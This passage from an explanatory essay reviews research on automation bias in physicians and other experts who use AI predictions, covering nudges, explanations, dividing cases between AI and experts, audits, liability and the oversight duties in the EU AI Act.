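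Physicians scored 75% unaided. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The model alone scored close to 90% and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly tested how much physicians gained from good advice and was not designed to test how well they resisted bad advice.

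### Warnings and nudges

An expert who has only been warned that an AI can be wrong still doesn't know which prediction to doubt. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who had learned about automation errors followed fewer wrong instructions than other students but missed just as many events that the automation did not announce. The Pakistani physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but a language model's mistakes still misled them.

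*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. Each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families.

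Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in gave the second group scores 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, similar errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points. The nudge may therefore have recovered about half of such a loss, but this comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

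The physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so it is unclear which one worked. The traffic light seems more likely to have worked because it distinguished between cases. A general accuracy figure could even be harmful if the system later gets worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure in the heart-sound trial may have led participants to overestimate the system, though they did not test this.

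The traffic light may also work less well for mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may share ChatGPT's natural ones, as the three models that Spiro tested on forecasting questions partly did. Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 10% of cases, and the light turns red for 90% of inserted errors, 50% of natural errors and 10% of correct answers. An answer with a green light would then have about a 1% chance of being wrong if the errors were inserted, but almost 6% if they were natural. A physician who had learned to trust the light on inserted errors would therefore trust it too much on natural ones.

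A perfect traffic light would improve the physician's final answer by giving her more AI output to rely on, so it would not make her judgement independent. If a hospital later used her answers as labels, it would be training its next model on answers influenced by four language models.

### Explanations

Developers often suggest explaining predictions to experts, because an expert who can see the reason for a prediction should be able to recognise a bad one. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard image model and others from a deliberately biased one, which, for instance,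 predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomised whether clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with a heatmap explaining them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations might have had no effect or might have undone as much as about 60% of the harm. The standard model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them.

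*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with a total of 731 people that suggest why the heatmaps helped so little. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A heatmap over the lower lung shows a clinician where to look, but she still has to solve the original problem of deciding whether the shadow there is pneumonia. If the heatmap covers the patient's shoulder, she can quickly see a reason to doubt the prediction, provided she knows the shoulder should not matter.

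People may not check a suggestion even when checking is easy. The Greek teachers had a list of correct answers beside the suggested mark, and their marks were still far from the fair one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a suggestion and its explanation at once did very badly when the suggestion was wrong. Both groups may have taken the extra detail as a sign that someone had already checked the suggestion.

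### Withholding the prediction or dividing the cases

If experts cannot use a prediction well, a hospital can stop showing it to them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from an experiment with 227 radiologists that, unless radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

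The following invented figures show how this could work. The AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 cases and uncertain about the other 400.

| Who decides | AI confident | AI uncertain | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 92% | 80% | 87% |
| Expert who sees the AI's prediction | 94% | 77% | 87% |
| AI alone | 97% | 65% | 84% |
| AI if it is confident, otherwise expert alone | 97% | 80% | 90% |

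Here, showing experts the prediction has no average benefit because it helps in one set of cases and harms in the other. Dividing the cases between the AI and the experts avoids the harm, raises accuracy by three points, and leaves the experts with 400 cases to read instead of 1,000. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, suggested a version of this in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing AI help only when they are unsure. The evidence for showing AI help to unsure clinicians is weaker, because the gains among uncertain radiologists could have come partly from reading the same X-ray again.

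The division depends on the AI's confidence being justified. In the example, no expert sees the AI's 18 confident mistakes, including any that a patient's history would have exposed. A hospital could have experts read a random 5% of the 600 confident cases. In those 30 cases, they would normally find about one AI error. If the AI's accuracy on confident cases fell from 97% to 87%, they would find about four. An audit this small might need several months to distinguish a real decline from chance.

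Without such an audit, the hospital also stops collecting human labels for the cases the AI decides, so a new model trained on its records would learn from the old model's output. The experts' judgement may also change, because they would see only difficult cases and would know that the AI had been uncertain about each one. This gives them some information about the prediction even when the number is hidden.

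Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) consider a wider range of policies in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. For each AI prediction, the designer can let the AI decide, show the prediction to a person, or tell the person something less precise. The designer can choose between these by measuring how often people are right at each probability they are shown, without a full theory of how people think.

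Suppose, for example, that people are right 70% of the time when they see a prediction of 50%, 75% when they see 60%, and 74% when they see 70%. If predictions of 50% and 70% are equally common, people who see the exact prediction are right 72% of the time on average. Telling them only that the prediction is either 50% or 70%, which averages 60%, might raise that to 75%, so the vaguer information would be better. If people were right only 71% of the time at 60%, exact predictions would be better.

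In the fact-checking experiment that Moehring described to Krass, people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and they gave the predictions too little weight. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people, who saw the full prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the predictions in the remaining cases added a negligible amount.

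This seems to conflict with the radiology results, in which mid-range predictions did harm, but the practical difference is small. If showing a prediction barely improves the decision, an organisation loses little accuracy by hiding it and gains a judgement it can use as an independent label. However, the fact-checkers were not professionals, and the private information people get from checking a statement differs from what they get from a patient's history. A hospital would have to measure the effect on its own experts before deciding whether to show or hide predictions.

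### Incentives and rules

Paying people for accuracy has done little to change how they use predictions. Bonuses made no clear difference to the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment or to the workers who checked emissions figures. People who are already trying to be accurate may not know what to do differently.

Legal liability could be a stronger incentive. In a 2026 experiment with mock jurors, 75% faulted a radiologist who had read a scan once, and 53% faulted one who had read it twice. If real jurors think similarly, hospitals have a reason to make radiologists read scans both before and after seeing the AI's output. But the experiment measured blame rather than accuracy, and a procedure can look careful without preventing errors, as the heart-sound trial suggests.

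A recorded first answer could also count against the radiologist. If she found a tumour unaided and then changed her mind because the AI had not marked it, a lawyer could use the record to show that she had first found it. Fear of this might make her keep her first answer even when the AI was right. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study were reluctant to revise their answers even without this threat.

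Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. For most kinds of system, the article does not require anyone to judge the case before seeing the output or to keep a record of that judgement. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though both may know what the system found.

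These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who may receive public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

Requiring experts to be aware of automation bias is a modest measure, given how little general warnings have achieved. Schlicker and colleagues argue that oversight needs a defined goal to be effective. They suggest that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants missed the first goal when the system was reliable and the second when it was not. They therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for noticing failures,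 since these organisations can monitor thousands of cases while a doctor sees only her own.

### What each measure protects

The measures are hard to rank because they protect different things. The table compares how each affects the expert's first judgement of a case, the final decision, and the data available for pooling, scoring or retraining.

| Measure | First judgement | Final decision | Data |
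|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Protected for that case | Mixed results; no help when the AI failed | Protected if stored separately |
| Accuracy ratings and traffic lights | Not protected | Better in one trial with planted errors | Not protected |
| Explanations | Not protected | Little or no protection from a biased model | Not protected |
| Hiding the prediction | Protected for that case | Loses any benefit of seeing it | Protected |
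| Letting the AI decide confident cases | No human judgement in those cases | Better if the confidence is justified | Human labels missing unless experts read a sample |
| Liability and oversight rules | Protected only if they require a first reading | Largely untested | Protected only if they require a record |

The best measure depends on the expert's role. A labeller should not see the prediction, because her answer is used only as data. When a doctor makes the final decision, helping her use the prediction well may benefit the patient more than keeping her judgement independent of it. If she is also the labeller, the hospital can ask for her answer before she sees the prediction, store that answer as the label, and treat the patient according to her final one.

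Asking the expert to adjust the model's prediction, as in the example of the nurse and the patient who lives alone, can also help keep the expert's judgement independent if the expert knows what the model leaves out. If having experts answer before they see the prediction would take too much time in every case, a hospital could do this in a random tenth of cases.
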